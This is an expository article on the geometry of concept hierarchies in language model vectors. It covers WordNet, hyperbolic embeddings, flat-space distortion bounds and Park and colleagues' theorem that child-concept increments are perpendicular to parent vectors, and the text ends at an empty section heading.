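# How language models encode concept hierarchies: hyperbolic, orthogonal and distance-based accounts

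## Taxonomies, tree distance and the vectors inside a language model

A taxonomy arranges concepts by how general they are. For example, *owl* comes under *bird*, which comes under *animal*, and *animal* comes under *organism*. Linguists call the more general term in a pair the hypernym and the more specific one the hyponym, so *animal* is a hypernym of *bird*. A large language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text rather than to learn a taxonomy, but it still answers "Is an owl a bird?" correctly. The model represents words as vectors, lists of often thousands of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space. Researchers have therefore asked whether the points for *owl*, *bird* and *animal* are arranged in a way that matches the taxonomy, and if so, what shape that arrangement has.

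### WordNet, which is almost a tree

Much of this research takes its taxonomy from WordNet, an English database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began to build by hand in 1985. Its unit is the synset, a set of words that share one sense. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of *board*, which belongs to one synset with *plank* and another with *committee*. One synset is a hyponym of another if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". The relation is transitive (an oak is a tree and a tree is a plant, so an oak is a plant) and runs one way only. Each concept inherits the features of everything above it and adds at least one that sets it apart from its siblings.

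Few chains in WordNet's noun hierarchy go more than ten levels deep, according to Miller and colleagues, and the long ones include technical terms, such as "equid" and "odd-toed ungulate" between "Shetland pony" and "mammal". The early database had 25 separate noun hierarchies, which later versions joined under a single root, *entity*. Version 3.0 has 82,115 noun synsets, according to WordNet's *wnstats* table. Princeton has since stopped developing WordNet, but development continues in a community edition, Open English Wordnet (2025).

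In a strict tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent. WordNet sometimes breaks this rule because a concept can belong to more than one category, as a piano is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture. Hristov (2025), in *Large Language Models for Lexical Resource Enhancement*, counted 1,421 synsets with two or more hypernyms, under 2% of the nouns. *Potato* has three: starches, solanaceous vegetables and root vegetables. The count somewhat understates how far WordNet departs from a tree, because every synset below one of these also has several paths to the root.

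A proper tree allows each concept only one parent, so anyone who needs one has to drop the others, and there is often no obvious right choice. Hristov and a colleague, Svetla Koeva, had earlier made these choices by hand, placing *potato* under solanaceous vegetables and *altar boy* under *boy* rather than *acolyte*. He then gave the same choices to four small language models. They matched the human choice between 45% and 54% of the time, roughly the rate expected from random guessing between two candidates, but they agreed with one another more often than that.

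Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, instead keep whichever of a synset's parents gives the longest route to the root, breaking ties alphabetically. They then remove synsets that have no usable word and attach each remaining one to its nearest surviving ancestor. This pruning changes the distances, so the "WordNet distance" between the same two concepts can differ between studies. For example, WordNet's chain from *canary* to *animal* runs through *finch*, *passerine*, *bird* and *vertebrate*, which makes five links. Without *passerine* and *vertebrate*, there would be three.

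WordNet also leaves out some of what people know about categories. Psychologists found in the 1970s that people confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird", although both statements express the same relation. If a model's vectors place *robin* closer than *ostrich* to *bird*, they depart from the taxonomy, but it would be odd to call that an error.

### A seven-node example

A small taxonomy of organisms, adapted from an example by Nava and Wyart, can illustrate most of the arguments. *Organism* is at the top, with *plant* and *animal* below it. *Flower* and *tree* are kinds of plant, and *bird* and *fish* are kinds of animal. This hierarchy is already pruned, since it omits *vertebrate* between *bird* and *animal*. The depth of a concept is the number of links between it and the top. The tree distance between two concepts is the number of links on the shortest path between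 them. The path from *bird* to *tree* goes up through *animal* to *organism* and down through *plant*, so the distance is 4.

| | Depth | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| plant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| animal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| flower | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
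| tree | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| bird | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| fish | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A geometry might encode distance, meaning how far apart two concepts are. It might also encode order, meaning which concept is above which. For example, *animal* is above *bird*, but neither *plant* nor *animal* is above the other. It might also encode generality, meaning how high up a concept sits, whatever its branch.

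Tree distance, containment and generality differ even in a taxonomy of seven nodes. The pairs *organism*–*bird*, *plant*–*animal* and *bird*–*fish* all have distance 2, but only in *organism*–*bird* does one concept contain the other. Distance also doesn't determine which concept is more general, since the chain *organism*, *animal*, *bird* has distances 1, 1 and 2 and would have the same distances with *bird* on top. Generality, in turn, doesn't determine containment, because *animal* is more general than *flower* but no flower is an animal.

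Distance and depth together determine the order of concepts in a tree. Concept *a* is above concept *b* exactly when *b* is deeper and the tree distance between them equals the difference in their depths. *Organism* is above *bird* because the distance and the difference in depth are both 2. *Animal* is not above *flower*, since the distance is 3 and the difference in depth is only 1. An experiment that recovers only tree distances from a model therefore doesn't show that the model represents which end of the tree is the root. If it recovers only depth, it doesn't show which concepts share a branch.

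Depth is a rough measure of generality, because concepts at the same depth in different parts of WordNet may not be equally general. Miller and colleagues place *roadster* six links below *artifact*, whereas their hierarchy of persons mostly has three or four levels.

### Where the vectors come from

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens and works with vectors of 2,048 numbers. The model first looks up a fixed vector for each token, called its input embedding. Each layer then computes a new vector at that token's position, called an activation, which depends on the text so far. The activation for "plant" can therefore differ between "she watered the plant" and "he works at the car plant".

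On the way out, the model compares the last layer's activation with another fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the final activation after a text x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y. The probability that y comes next is

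$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. If the vocabulary had two tokens and their dot products were 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12.

Fixed vectors are convenient because each token has exactly one and the researcher doesn't have to choose a prompt. But this makes ambiguous words hard to handle, because the one unembedding vector for "plant" has to represent both the living thing and the factory. WordNet lists 15,935 nouns with more than one sense, and these have 2.79 senses each on average. Terms that span several tokens, such as "sea turtle", have no unembedding vector of their own.

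Nava and Wyart handle both problems by excluding words and synsets. They keep only the 17,566 nouns that match a single Gemma token. For each synset, they then look for the word whose recorded uses are most concentrated in that sense, and they discard the synset if no word stands out. This leaves 11,735 synset-word pairs, covering about one in seven noun synsets.

Activations avoid some of this loss. By the last token of "Sea Turtle", the model has been able to combine the pieces, and a surrounding sentence can settle the sense of an ambiguous word. But researchers have to choose a layer and a prompt, and a result may hold for one choice and fail for another. In their check on activations, Nava and Wyart use the exact middle layer and the word alone, which rules out tuning these choices but leaves ambiguous words without context.

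The vector for the token "bird" represents one word, whereas a vector for the concept should also reflect owls and robins. Park and colleagues define a concept as the set of all tokens that have an attribute, so one concept is below another when its set lies inside the other's. Their concept vectors represent membership ("is an animal"), and the increment from parent to child is the child's concept vector minus the parent's. Studies of single-word vectors and studies of concept vectors can get different results for the same model without contradicting each other.

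### Measuring lengths, angles and distances

The norm of a vector is its length, so the vector (3, 4) has norm √(3² + 4²) = 5. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. It depends only on their directions, and is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96.

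The angles between unembedding vectors can change without changing the model's predictions. Next-token probabilities depend only on the dot products between the final activation and the unembedding vectors. Doubling the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halving the first coordinate of every final activation would therefore leave all the probabilities the same. But it would turn the perpendicular unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Park and colleagues note that the same freedom exists for any invertible change of coordinates, so they have to choose coordinates before they can call any vectors perpendicular.

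Their choice is whitening. This shifts a set of vectors to have zero mean and then rescales the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions, with no correlations. For a vector *v*, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ taken over the whole vocabulary, the whitened vector is

$$\tilde v=\Sigma^{-1/2}(v-\mu)$$

Suppose a vocabulary's vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and standard deviations of 10 and 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Whitening can therefore make nearly parallel vectors perpendicular, so it needs scrutiny in any argument about right angles.

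Researchers often compare vector distances with tree distances using a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which measures only how similarly two lists rank the same items. If four pairs of concepts have tree distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and their vectors are 0.1, 0.2, 5 and 90 apart, the correlation is a perfect 1. Swapping the last two vector distances lowers it to 0.8. Rank correlation is suitable here because nobody expects a model to space its vectors in units of WordNet links, but the score can be high even when the proportions are badly distorted.

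Sometimes the raw distances show little and the structure may still be present in some of the directions. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property out of the activations while the language model itself stays fixed. It might output one concept's own place, for instance a depth of 2 for *bird*; call that a coordinate-style readout. A distance probe works on pairs. In the version that Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, apply to WordNet, training looks for a matrix *B* that minimises

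$$\sum_{(i,j)}\Big|\,\lVert (h_i-h_j)B\rVert^2-d_{ij}\Big|$$

where *h* are the activations and *d* the tree distances. After the map, *bird* and *fish* should have a squared distance of 2, and *bird* and *tree* one of 4. The square looks arbitrary but fits trees well. If each of the six links in the example were a step of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, Pythagoras would make every squared distance equal to the tree distance.

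A probe can also succeed by fitting a pattern that the model never had. A map from 2,048 coordinates to the 200 output dimensions that Orhan and colleagues use for scoring has 409,600 adjustable numbers, which may be enough to do this. Researchers therefore usually score the probe on words left out of its training and run the same probe on a network with random, untrained weights.

The shuffled baseline guards against a different mistake, which is crediting the taxonomy with a pattern that has nothing to do with it. It repeats the whole analysis after randomly reassigning the vectors to the words, which breaks the link between vectors and meanings but leaves the vectors themselves unchanged. There are 5,040 ways to assign seven vectors to the seven nodes, and only 8 of them preserve all the family relations, so a random shuffle almost always breaks the tree. Nava and Wyart run the shuffle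 once across their whole vocabulary and once within a single tree of 15 concepts. The shuffle within one tree is the stricter control because it keeps the same 15 vectors, so good results cannot come merely from the words sharing a topic.

### Four accounts of the shape

One proposal is that language models encode concept hierarchies in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with depth. Park and colleagues argue for ordinary flat space, in which a child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus an increment at a right angle to it. Another account treats a concept as a region bounded by its attributes, with the region for *bird* inside the region for *animal*. Nava and Wyart argue that word statistics alone are enough to produce the geometry, because words for nearby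 concepts appear near each other more often in text. Their account of the geometry's origin can be compatible with a description of its shape. They accept that the right angles are approximately present and dispute only that they need a special explanation.

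## The case for hyperbolic space

The argument for hyperbolic space starts from how fast a tree grows. If every concept has two children, there are 1,024 concepts ten links below the root and about a million twenty links below it. Suppose we draw this tree on flat paper, with the root in the center and the concepts at each depth on a circle whose radius equals that depth. The tenth circle is about 63 units long, which leaves 0.06 units for each of its 1,024 concepts, but even siblings should be 2 units apart because they are two links apart in the tree. The twentieth circle is only twice as long and would hold about a thousand times as many concepts.

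The hyperbolic plane is a surface with the same negative curvature everywhere, a little like a saddle at every point. A circle of radius *r* on it has length 2π sinh *r*, where sinh *r* = (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2. The tenth circle is about 69,000 units long and the twentieth about 1.5 billion, so the room per concept increases with depth instead of running out. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same contrast for any fixed number of dimensions *n*, where the volume of a ball grows like *r*ⁿ in flat space and like e^((n−1)r) in hyperbolic space. In *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, Nickel and Kiela (2017) concluded that flat vectors need more and more dimensions as a hierarchy becomes more complex, whereas two hyperbolic dimensions are enough for a single tree.

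Mathematicians measure the effect of a lack of room as distortion, which is the largest factor by which an embedding stretches any distance, divided by the smallest. An embedding that doubles some tree distances and leaves the others unchanged has a distortion of 2, while one that doubles them all has a distortion of 1, the lowest possible. *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2003) proved that any tree of *n* nodes fits into the flat plane with a distortion of order √*n*, and that for some trees no lower order is possible. For a tree with as many nodes as WordNet has noun synsets, √*n* is 287.

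### Distance in the Poincaré ball

The Poincaré ball is a map of hyperbolic space that squeezes all of it into the inside of an ordinary ball of radius 1. Like a world map, it shows some regions much smaller than they are. The true distance between two points *u* and *v* is

$$d(u,v)=\operatorname{arcosh}\left(1+\frac{2\,\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

where arcosh is the inverse of cosh *x* = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. The numerator contains the ordinary distance on the map. The denominator shrinks towards zero as either point approaches the edge, so the same gap on the map represents a longer and longer distance.

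For example, the points (0, 0.05) and (0, −0.05) lie near the centre, 0.1 apart on the map. Their denominator is 0.995 and their hyperbolic distance is 0.20. The points (0.99, 0.05) and (0.99, −0.05) are also 0.1 apart on the map but lie near the edge. Their denominator is 0.0003, so their hyperbolic distance is 4.90, about 24 times as great.

Shortest paths also behave much as they do in a tree, where the only way from *flower* to *tree* is through *plant*. If two points are equally far from the centre and in perpendicular directions from it, the direct route between them in flat space is always 71% as long as the route through the centre. In the Poincaré ball, if both points have norm 0.5, the direct route is 1.68 and the route through the centre is 2.20, so the direct route is 76% as long. At norm 0.99, the lengths are 9.89 and 10.59, or 93%. The direct route is never more than about 0.69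 shorter, so the relative difference shrinks as the points move outward.

### Sarkar's construction

Sarkar used this property in 2011 to place any tree in the hyperbolic plane with a distortion as close to 1 as desired. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure and works out what it requires. The procedure works as follows on the seven-node tree of organisms.

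1. Choose a length τ for every link. Put *organism* at the centre, with *plant* and *animal* on opposite sides of it at hyperbolic distance τ.
2. Reflect the disc so that *plant* moves to the centre. The reflection changes positions on the map but preserves every hyperbolic distance.
3. Place *flower* and *tree* at distance τ from *plant*, so that they and *organism* lie in three directions 120° apart. Then undo the reflection.
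4. Do the same for *animal* and its children. In a deeper tree, continue row by row, and at the end divide all distances by τ.

Every link now has exactly the right length. The only errors come from the shortcuts past each node, and a longer τ makes these proportionally smaller. De Sa and colleagues give the length that guarantees a distortion of at most 1 + ε:

$$\tau=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\cdot 2\log\frac{\deg_{\max}}{\pi/2}$$

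Here deg_max is the largest number of neighbours that any node has, which is 3 in the example. For a distortion of at most 1.1, τ is 14.2. *Flower* and *tree* are then 28.2 apart instead of 28.5, an error of about 1%, which is well within the guarantee.

Two dimensions are enough only if the coordinates are stored with very high precision. With τ at 14.2, *plant* lies about a millionth of a unit from the edge of the map and *flower* about a trillionth, and a computer that rounds either gap to zero can no longer represent the point's position. The number of bits needed grows in proportion to the longest path in the tree, but only with the logarithm of the largest number of neighbours any node has (deg_max). De Sa and colleagues needed almost 500 bits per number to place WordNet in two dimensions, when ordinary computer arithmetic uses 32 or 64. In ten dimensions they needed only 32. More dimensions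 help because a node's children can spread out further, but according to *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (2025), the required precision stops falling once the number of dimensions exceeds roughly the logarithm of deg_max.

### Poincaré embeddings of WordNet

Sarkar's construction starts from a finished tree. Nickel and Kiela, then at Facebook AI Research, instead trained the positions from a list of related pairs. The list contained 743,241 pairs of WordNet nouns in which one noun is an ancestor of the other. It included *owl*–*animal* as well as *owl*–*bird*, so it didn't show directly which pairs were a single link apart. Training minimised the loss

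$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(u,v)}\log\frac{e^{-d(u,v)}}{\sum_{v'}e^{-d(u,v')}}$$

in which *v′* runs over *v* itself and ten randomly chosen nouns unrelated to *u*. The loss is low when related nouns are closer together than unrelated ones. If *owl* were 1 from *bird* and there were only two unrelated nouns, at distances 3 and 4, the fraction would be 0.84 and this pair would add 0.17 to the loss. Moving *bird* further away would increase the loss.

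General nouns tend to end up near the centre, even though this loss doesn't depend on which noun is more general. This is because a general noun has to be close to many others, and the points close to many others are near the centre.

To test the embeddings, Nickel and Kiela took each pair of related nouns and ranked the second noun among all those unrelated to the first, by distance from the first. A perfect mean rank would be 1. With five dimensions, the Poincaré embeddings had a mean rank of 4.9, while flat embeddings trained on the same pairs had 3,542. With 200 dimensions, the flat embeddings still had a mean rank of 1,157. A second flat baseline, which also learned one shift vector so that the order within a pair mattered, had a mean rank of 91. Nickel and Kiela also reported mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the related nouns come first in the ranking. De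 Sa and colleagues later scored 0.989 on this measure using Sarkar's method in two dimensions.

These flat baselines turned out to be much too weak. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, reran the experiment with Nickel and Kiela's own released code and got very different scores for flat space:

| Mean average precision | 5 dimensions | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
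|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, as published in 2017 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 0.162 | 0.168 |
| Flat, 2021 rerun | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.112 | 0.889 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
| Poincaré, as published in 2017 | 0.823 | 0.851 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.870 |
| Poincaré, 2021 rerun | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.893 |

Nickel and Kiela told Bansal and Benton that the original flat embeddings had been trained with a form of regularisation, a restriction on the vectors that the released code switches off. Bansal and Benton suspected that it had kept the flat vectors inside a ball of radius 1. When they imposed this limit themselves, the score at 100 dimensions dropped from 0.917 to 0.112, close to the published figure. A limit of 5 did not lower the score. The restriction to radius 1 is natural for Poincaré embeddings because distances inside their ball are unlimited, whereas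 points in a flat ball of the same size can be at most 2 apart.

In this experiment, curved space therefore has an advantage up to 20 dimensions, but the advantage disappears by 50. Bansal and Benton tested only how well the embeddings reproduce pairs they were trained on. Nickel and Kiela also tested held-out pairs, on which their five-dimensional Poincaré embeddings scored 0.825, compared with 0.490 for 200-dimensional flat embeddings. That gap is weak evidence until someone repeats the test with better flat baselines.

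### Better training and an explicit is-above relation

The Poincaré formula is awkward for a computer because its denominator can come very close to zero. Nickel and Kiela (2018), in *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry*, avoid the fraction by using another map of the same space. The Lorentz model adds one coordinate, *x*₀, and places the points on a bowl-shaped surface. Distances on it are

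$$d(x,y)=\operatorname{arcosh}\left(x_0y_0-\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_iy_i\right)$$

Dividing every coordinate except *x*₀ by *x*₀ + 1 turns a Lorentz point into a Poincaré point without changing any distance. Both versions can therefore represent exactly the same trees, so any gain from the Lorentz version must come from easier training. With five dimensions, the published average precision on WordNet rose from 0.823 for the Poincaré version to 0.923 for the Lorentz version. Bansal and Benton's rerun found a smaller gain, from 0.856 to 0.874, and they attribute the higher published score mostly to a more thorough search for good training settings.

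Both versions still lack an explicit is-above relation, since distance is the same in both directions. Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, object to this and also observe that the 2017 loss pushes most points up against the edge of the ball. They give each concept a cone that starts at its point and opens away from the centre. *Bird* counts as a kind of *animal* if the point for *bird* lies inside the cone for *animal*. They derive the width of the cones from the requirement that if *bird* is in the cone for *animal*, the whole cone for *bird* must be too. If the point for *owl* is in the *bird* cone, it is then also in the *animal* cone, as the is-a relation requires. Ganea and colleagues report that the cones predict missing hypernym pairs better than Poincaré embeddings do. They also derive cones for flat space, so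 an is-above relation doesn't in itself require curvature, but curvature provides the room to keep many cones from overlapping.

Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, drop curvature altogether and place WordNet in the flat spacetime of special relativity, with two dimensions of space and one of time. In that theory, one event can influence another only if a signal no faster than light could travel between them. The embedding uses this as the is-above relation, so *animal* is above *bird* if *bird* comes later and the gap in time is larger than their distance in space. If *animal* is at time 1, *bird* is at time 3 and they are 1.5 apart in space, *animal* is above *bird* because the time gap of 2 is more than 1.5.

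Their algorithm gives every noun a fixed random position in space and an initial time of zero. For each known is-a pair, it then moves the child later in time until the condition holds. To find a noun's parent, it picks, from the nouns that could have influenced that noun, the one separated from it by the smallest spacetime interval. This recovers about 90% of the chains up to the root, and a repair step then moves the misplaced nouns until all the chains match WordNet.

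Anabalón and colleagues call the result a perfect embedding of 82,115 nouns. They kept one chain of ancestors per noun and dropped the others, and they warn that this makes their scores only roughly comparable with those of Poincaré embeddings. They also embedded the 1,182 nouns under *mammal*, this time keeping the double parents. Their procedure repairs its output until it matches the answer, so a perfect score shows that the method can store a tree compactly but is not evidence that it can predict anything new. Their suggestion that all discrete data may be three-dimensional goes far beyond what a test on one dictionary can show. Still, the result weakens the case for curvature, because a few flat dimensions can hold the whole hierarchy if order rather than distance encodes it.

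### Does the argument apply to a language model?

All of these methods take the hierarchy as input, either as a finished tree or as a list of related pairs, so their scores measure how well a space can hold a taxonomy. A language model is trained on text, and its vectors can have any arrangement that helps predict the next token, including one that wastes space. A good Poincaré embedding of WordNet is therefore no evidence that a language model's own vectors are hyperbolic.

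The volume argument might still give a reason to expect hyperbolic geometry if flat space had too little room for the taxonomy, but how much room it has depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Babilon and colleagues give the volume bound for the simplest case, one parent with *n* − 1 children. In *d* flat dimensions, the distortion is at least of order *n*^(1/d). For *n* = 82,115 and leaving constant factors aside, this is 287 in two dimensions, 3.1 in ten and 1.25 in fifty. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B it is 1.006, which is too small to be an obstacle.

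Rawal and Vishwanath (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning*, apply the volume argument to learning. If flat vectors have to stay inside a ball of fixed size, some concepts from distant branches end up very close together. A predictor that tells them apart must change its output sharply over a tiny distance, and learning such a predictor takes exponentially many training examples. Hyperbolic vectors avoid this problem. But the crowding again depends on the depth of the tree divided by the number of dimensions. For a binary tree of depth 20, their bound limits the gap between some distant pair to roughly 3% of the ball's scale in two dimensions, but only to 87% in fifty and to more than 99% in 2,048. Rawal and Vishwanath also prove that, whatever the shape of the space, any linear readout with *k* dimensions can capture only about *k* independent distinctions in the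 hierarchy.

Flat space has another problem, which extra dimensions don't solve. In the seven-node tree, *plant* is one link from each of *organism*, *flower* and *tree*, and these three are two links from one another. To get these distances right, *plant* would have to be exactly halfway between *organism* and *flower* and also halfway between *organism* and *tree*, which would put *flower* and *tree* at the same point.

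In 1986, the mathematician Jean Bourgain proved that embedding a complete binary tree of depth *n* in flat space distorts its distances by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √(log *n*), however many dimensions the space has. Linial and Saks give a short proof in *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees* (2003). They average over forks of many sizes, where a fork is a path that splits into two branches of equal length. They show that any flat embedding must contain a fork whose branches both continue almost straight on from the stem, which brings their tips too close together. They add that the bound is tight, since Bourgain also found an embedding that achieves this rate. According to *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007), Bourgain used his result to show that the hyperbolic plane can't be embedded in flat space of any dimension with bounded distortion.

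Flat space can never fully reproduce hyperbolic space, but for trees of realistic size the difference is small. The distortion grows as √(log *n*), where *n* is the tree's depth, so going from depth 10 to depth 20 multiplies the number of leaves in a binary tree by 1,024 but raises √(log *n*) by only 14%. *Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate* (Kloeckner, 2013) gives an explicit lower bound whose main term is √(log₂ *n*)/(2√2). This term reaches 2 only when the tree is 2³² (more than four billion) links deep, while WordNet's noun hierarchy is 19 links deep. The true distortion may be higher than this bound, but it grows just as slowly. In terms of the number of nodes *N*, the rate is √(log log *N*), and *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds of this order for a broader class of tree-like structures. If squared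 distances stand for tree distances, as in the distance probe, flat space can represent a tree exactly.

A model may not need to preserve every distance. *A universal threshold for geometric embeddings of trees* (Altschuler, Dodos and colleagues, 2025) considers embeddings that only have to place linked nodes within distance 1 of each other and all other pairs further apart. For a large tree with *N* nodes and a limited number of links per node, this takes between ½ and 64 times log *N*/log log *N* dimensions. For a tree the size of WordNet, that would be between 2 and 300. This range is only a rough guide, because the theorem covers sufficiently large trees and some WordNet nouns have many children.

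Flat space can also represent the is-above relation in few dimensions. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (You, Jayaram and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, gives every concept two vectors, one for when it is the query and one for when it is a possible answer. The answer vectors can be random, since random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The query vector for *owl* is the sum of the answer vectors for *owl*, *bird*, *animal* and so on up the tree, scaled to a standard length. Its dot product is then high with each of these answer vectors and close to zero with all the others. The paper proves that this works when the number of dimensions is proportional to the number of ancestors times the logarithm of the number of concepts.

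They also trained such vectors on WordNet. With 64 dimensions, the vectors retrieved 71% of the correct ancestors after ordinary training and 92% after an additional round of training on distant pairs. With 16 dimensions, even the improved method reached only 60%. Curved space still seems to do better with very few dimensions. On a test that compares scores with people's ratings of how strongly one thing is a kind of another, five-dimensional flat vectors from You and colleagues had a rank correlation of 0.415, compared with 0.512 for Nickel and Kiela's Poincaré embeddings of the same size.

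The argument could still matter for a language model if the model used only a few of its thousands of dimensions for the taxonomy. It might, since the same vectors also have to encode grammar, topic, style and whatever else helps with prediction. Researchers have to check this by measuring the curvature of the models' own vectors, because the geometry of trees doesn't show how models divide up their space.

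## The case for flat space with perpendicular refinements

Park and colleagues derive their geometry from what a concept vector should do rather than from the shape of a tree. Adding the vector for *animal* to a model's final activation should make animal words more likely as the next token, but it should not change the probability of *dog* relative to *cat*, because both are animals. They use this requirement and a suitable choice of coordinates to prove that the vector for a parent concept is perpendicular to the vector that must be added to it to reach any of its children.

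### What a concept vector has to do

Park and colleagues write Y(*w*) for the set of tokens that belong to a concept *w*, and they call *z* subordinate to *w* if Y(*z*) ⊆ Y(*w*). For example, *bird* is subordinate to *animal*. A choice between two concepts can also be subordinate. The choice between *dog* and *cat* is subordinate to *animal* because both are animals. The choice between *dog* and *eagle* is not subordinate to the choice between *bird* and *mammal*, because a dog is a mammal and an eagle is a bird. Two concepts are causally separable if their values can vary freely, like the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to.

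A vector ℓ_w represents *w* if, for every activation ℓ and every positive number α,

$$P(w\mid \ell+\alpha\ell_w)>P(w\mid\ell)\quad\text{and}\quad P(Z\mid \ell+\alpha\ell_w)=P(Z\mid\ell)$$

The second condition covers every choice *Z* that is subordinate to *w* or causally separable from it. If *Z* is the choice between *dog* and *cat*, P(*Z*) is the probability of each word given that the next token is one of the two.

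Three of the four researchers had previously used a version of this definition that required only causally separable concepts to stay unchanged. That version worked for contrasts between matched pairs of words, such as *king* and *queen*. But *dog* has no non-animal counterpart, so "is an animal" needed a definition that works without pairs.

### The theorem about length

Each token *y* has an unembedding vector *g*(*y*) in the chosen coordinates. Adding ℓ_w to the activation raises the logit, or score, of *y* by the dot product ℓ_w · *g*(*y*). This multiplies the odds of *cat* against *dog* by the exponential of ℓ_w · (*g*(cat) − *g*(dog)). If ℓ_w is the vector for *animal*, these odds must not change, so *cat* and *dog* must have the same dot product with ℓ_w. The same argument applies to any two animal words, or any two words that aren't animals, such as *oak* and *piano*. The animal words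 must have the higher dot product, because adding ℓ_w has to raise their odds against the other words.

Shifting all the unembedding vectors by the same amount leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so Park and colleagues can choose an origin at which the lower value is zero. The definition still fixes only a direction, since α can be any positive number. They settle the length by setting it equal to the dot product that a member word has with a vector of length 1 in that direction. This gives

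$$\ell_w\cdot g(y)=\begin{cases}\lVert\ell_w\rVert^2 & \text{if } y\in Y(w)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A toy vocabulary of three tokens in two dimensions satisfies this rule exactly:

| Dot product with | *owl* = (1, 1) | *trout* = (1, −1) | *oak* = (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *animal* = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *bird* = (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| increment from *animal* to *bird* = (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

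The squared norms of the *animal* and *bird* vectors are 1 and 2, and these are the dot products that their members have.

According to the theorem, an ostrich is as much a bird as a robin is. This matches the taxonomy, but people take longer to recognize an ostrich as a bird. Park and colleagues don't expect trained vectors to fit the theorem exactly. They expect the members of a concept to scatter around one value and all other words around zero, with a gap that is large compared with the scatter.

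### From the first theorem to the right angle

In the last row of the table, the increment has a positive dot product with the bird, a negative one with the other animal and zero with the tree. Adding it raises the odds of birds relative to other animals, so it represents the choice between "bird" and "animal other than a bird". This choice is subordinate to *animal*, so by definition adding the *animal* vector must not change the odds between the two options. The *animal* vector is therefore perpendicular to *g*(owl) − *g*(trout), which is (0, 2). The increment, (0, 1), points the same way, so the *animal* vector is perpendicular to it too.

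The step from (0, 2) to (0, 1) depends on the coordinates. The definition restricts only dot products between concept vectors, which we add to activations, and unembedding vectors, which belong to tokens, while the theorem is about the angle between two concept vectors. To connect the two, Park and colleagues use coordinates in which a contrast points in the same direction in activation space and unembedding space. They call the dot product in these coordinates the causal inner product.

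The right angle has a useful consequence. The parent's vector and the increment are the two short sides of a right triangle, and the child's vector is the long side. By Pythagoras,

$$\lVert\ell_{\text{child}}\rVert^2=\lVert\ell_{\text{parent}}\rVert^2+\lVert\ell_{\text{child}}-\ell_{\text{parent}}\rVert^2$$

A child's vector is thus never shorter than its parent's. Successive increments must also be perpendicular to each other. Suppose the squared norms for *organism*, *animal* and *bird* are 1, 3 and 6. The squared length of the increment is then 2 from *organism* to *animal*, 3 from *animal* to *bird*, and 5 from *organism* directly to *bird*. Since 2 + 3 = 5, the first two increments are perpendicular.

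The theorem also covers differences between sibling concepts. The vector for *animal* and the difference between *animal* and *plant* are both perpendicular to the difference between *bird* and *fish*. Moving from plants to animals along this direction therefore doesn't favor birds over fish.

### Categories as polytopes

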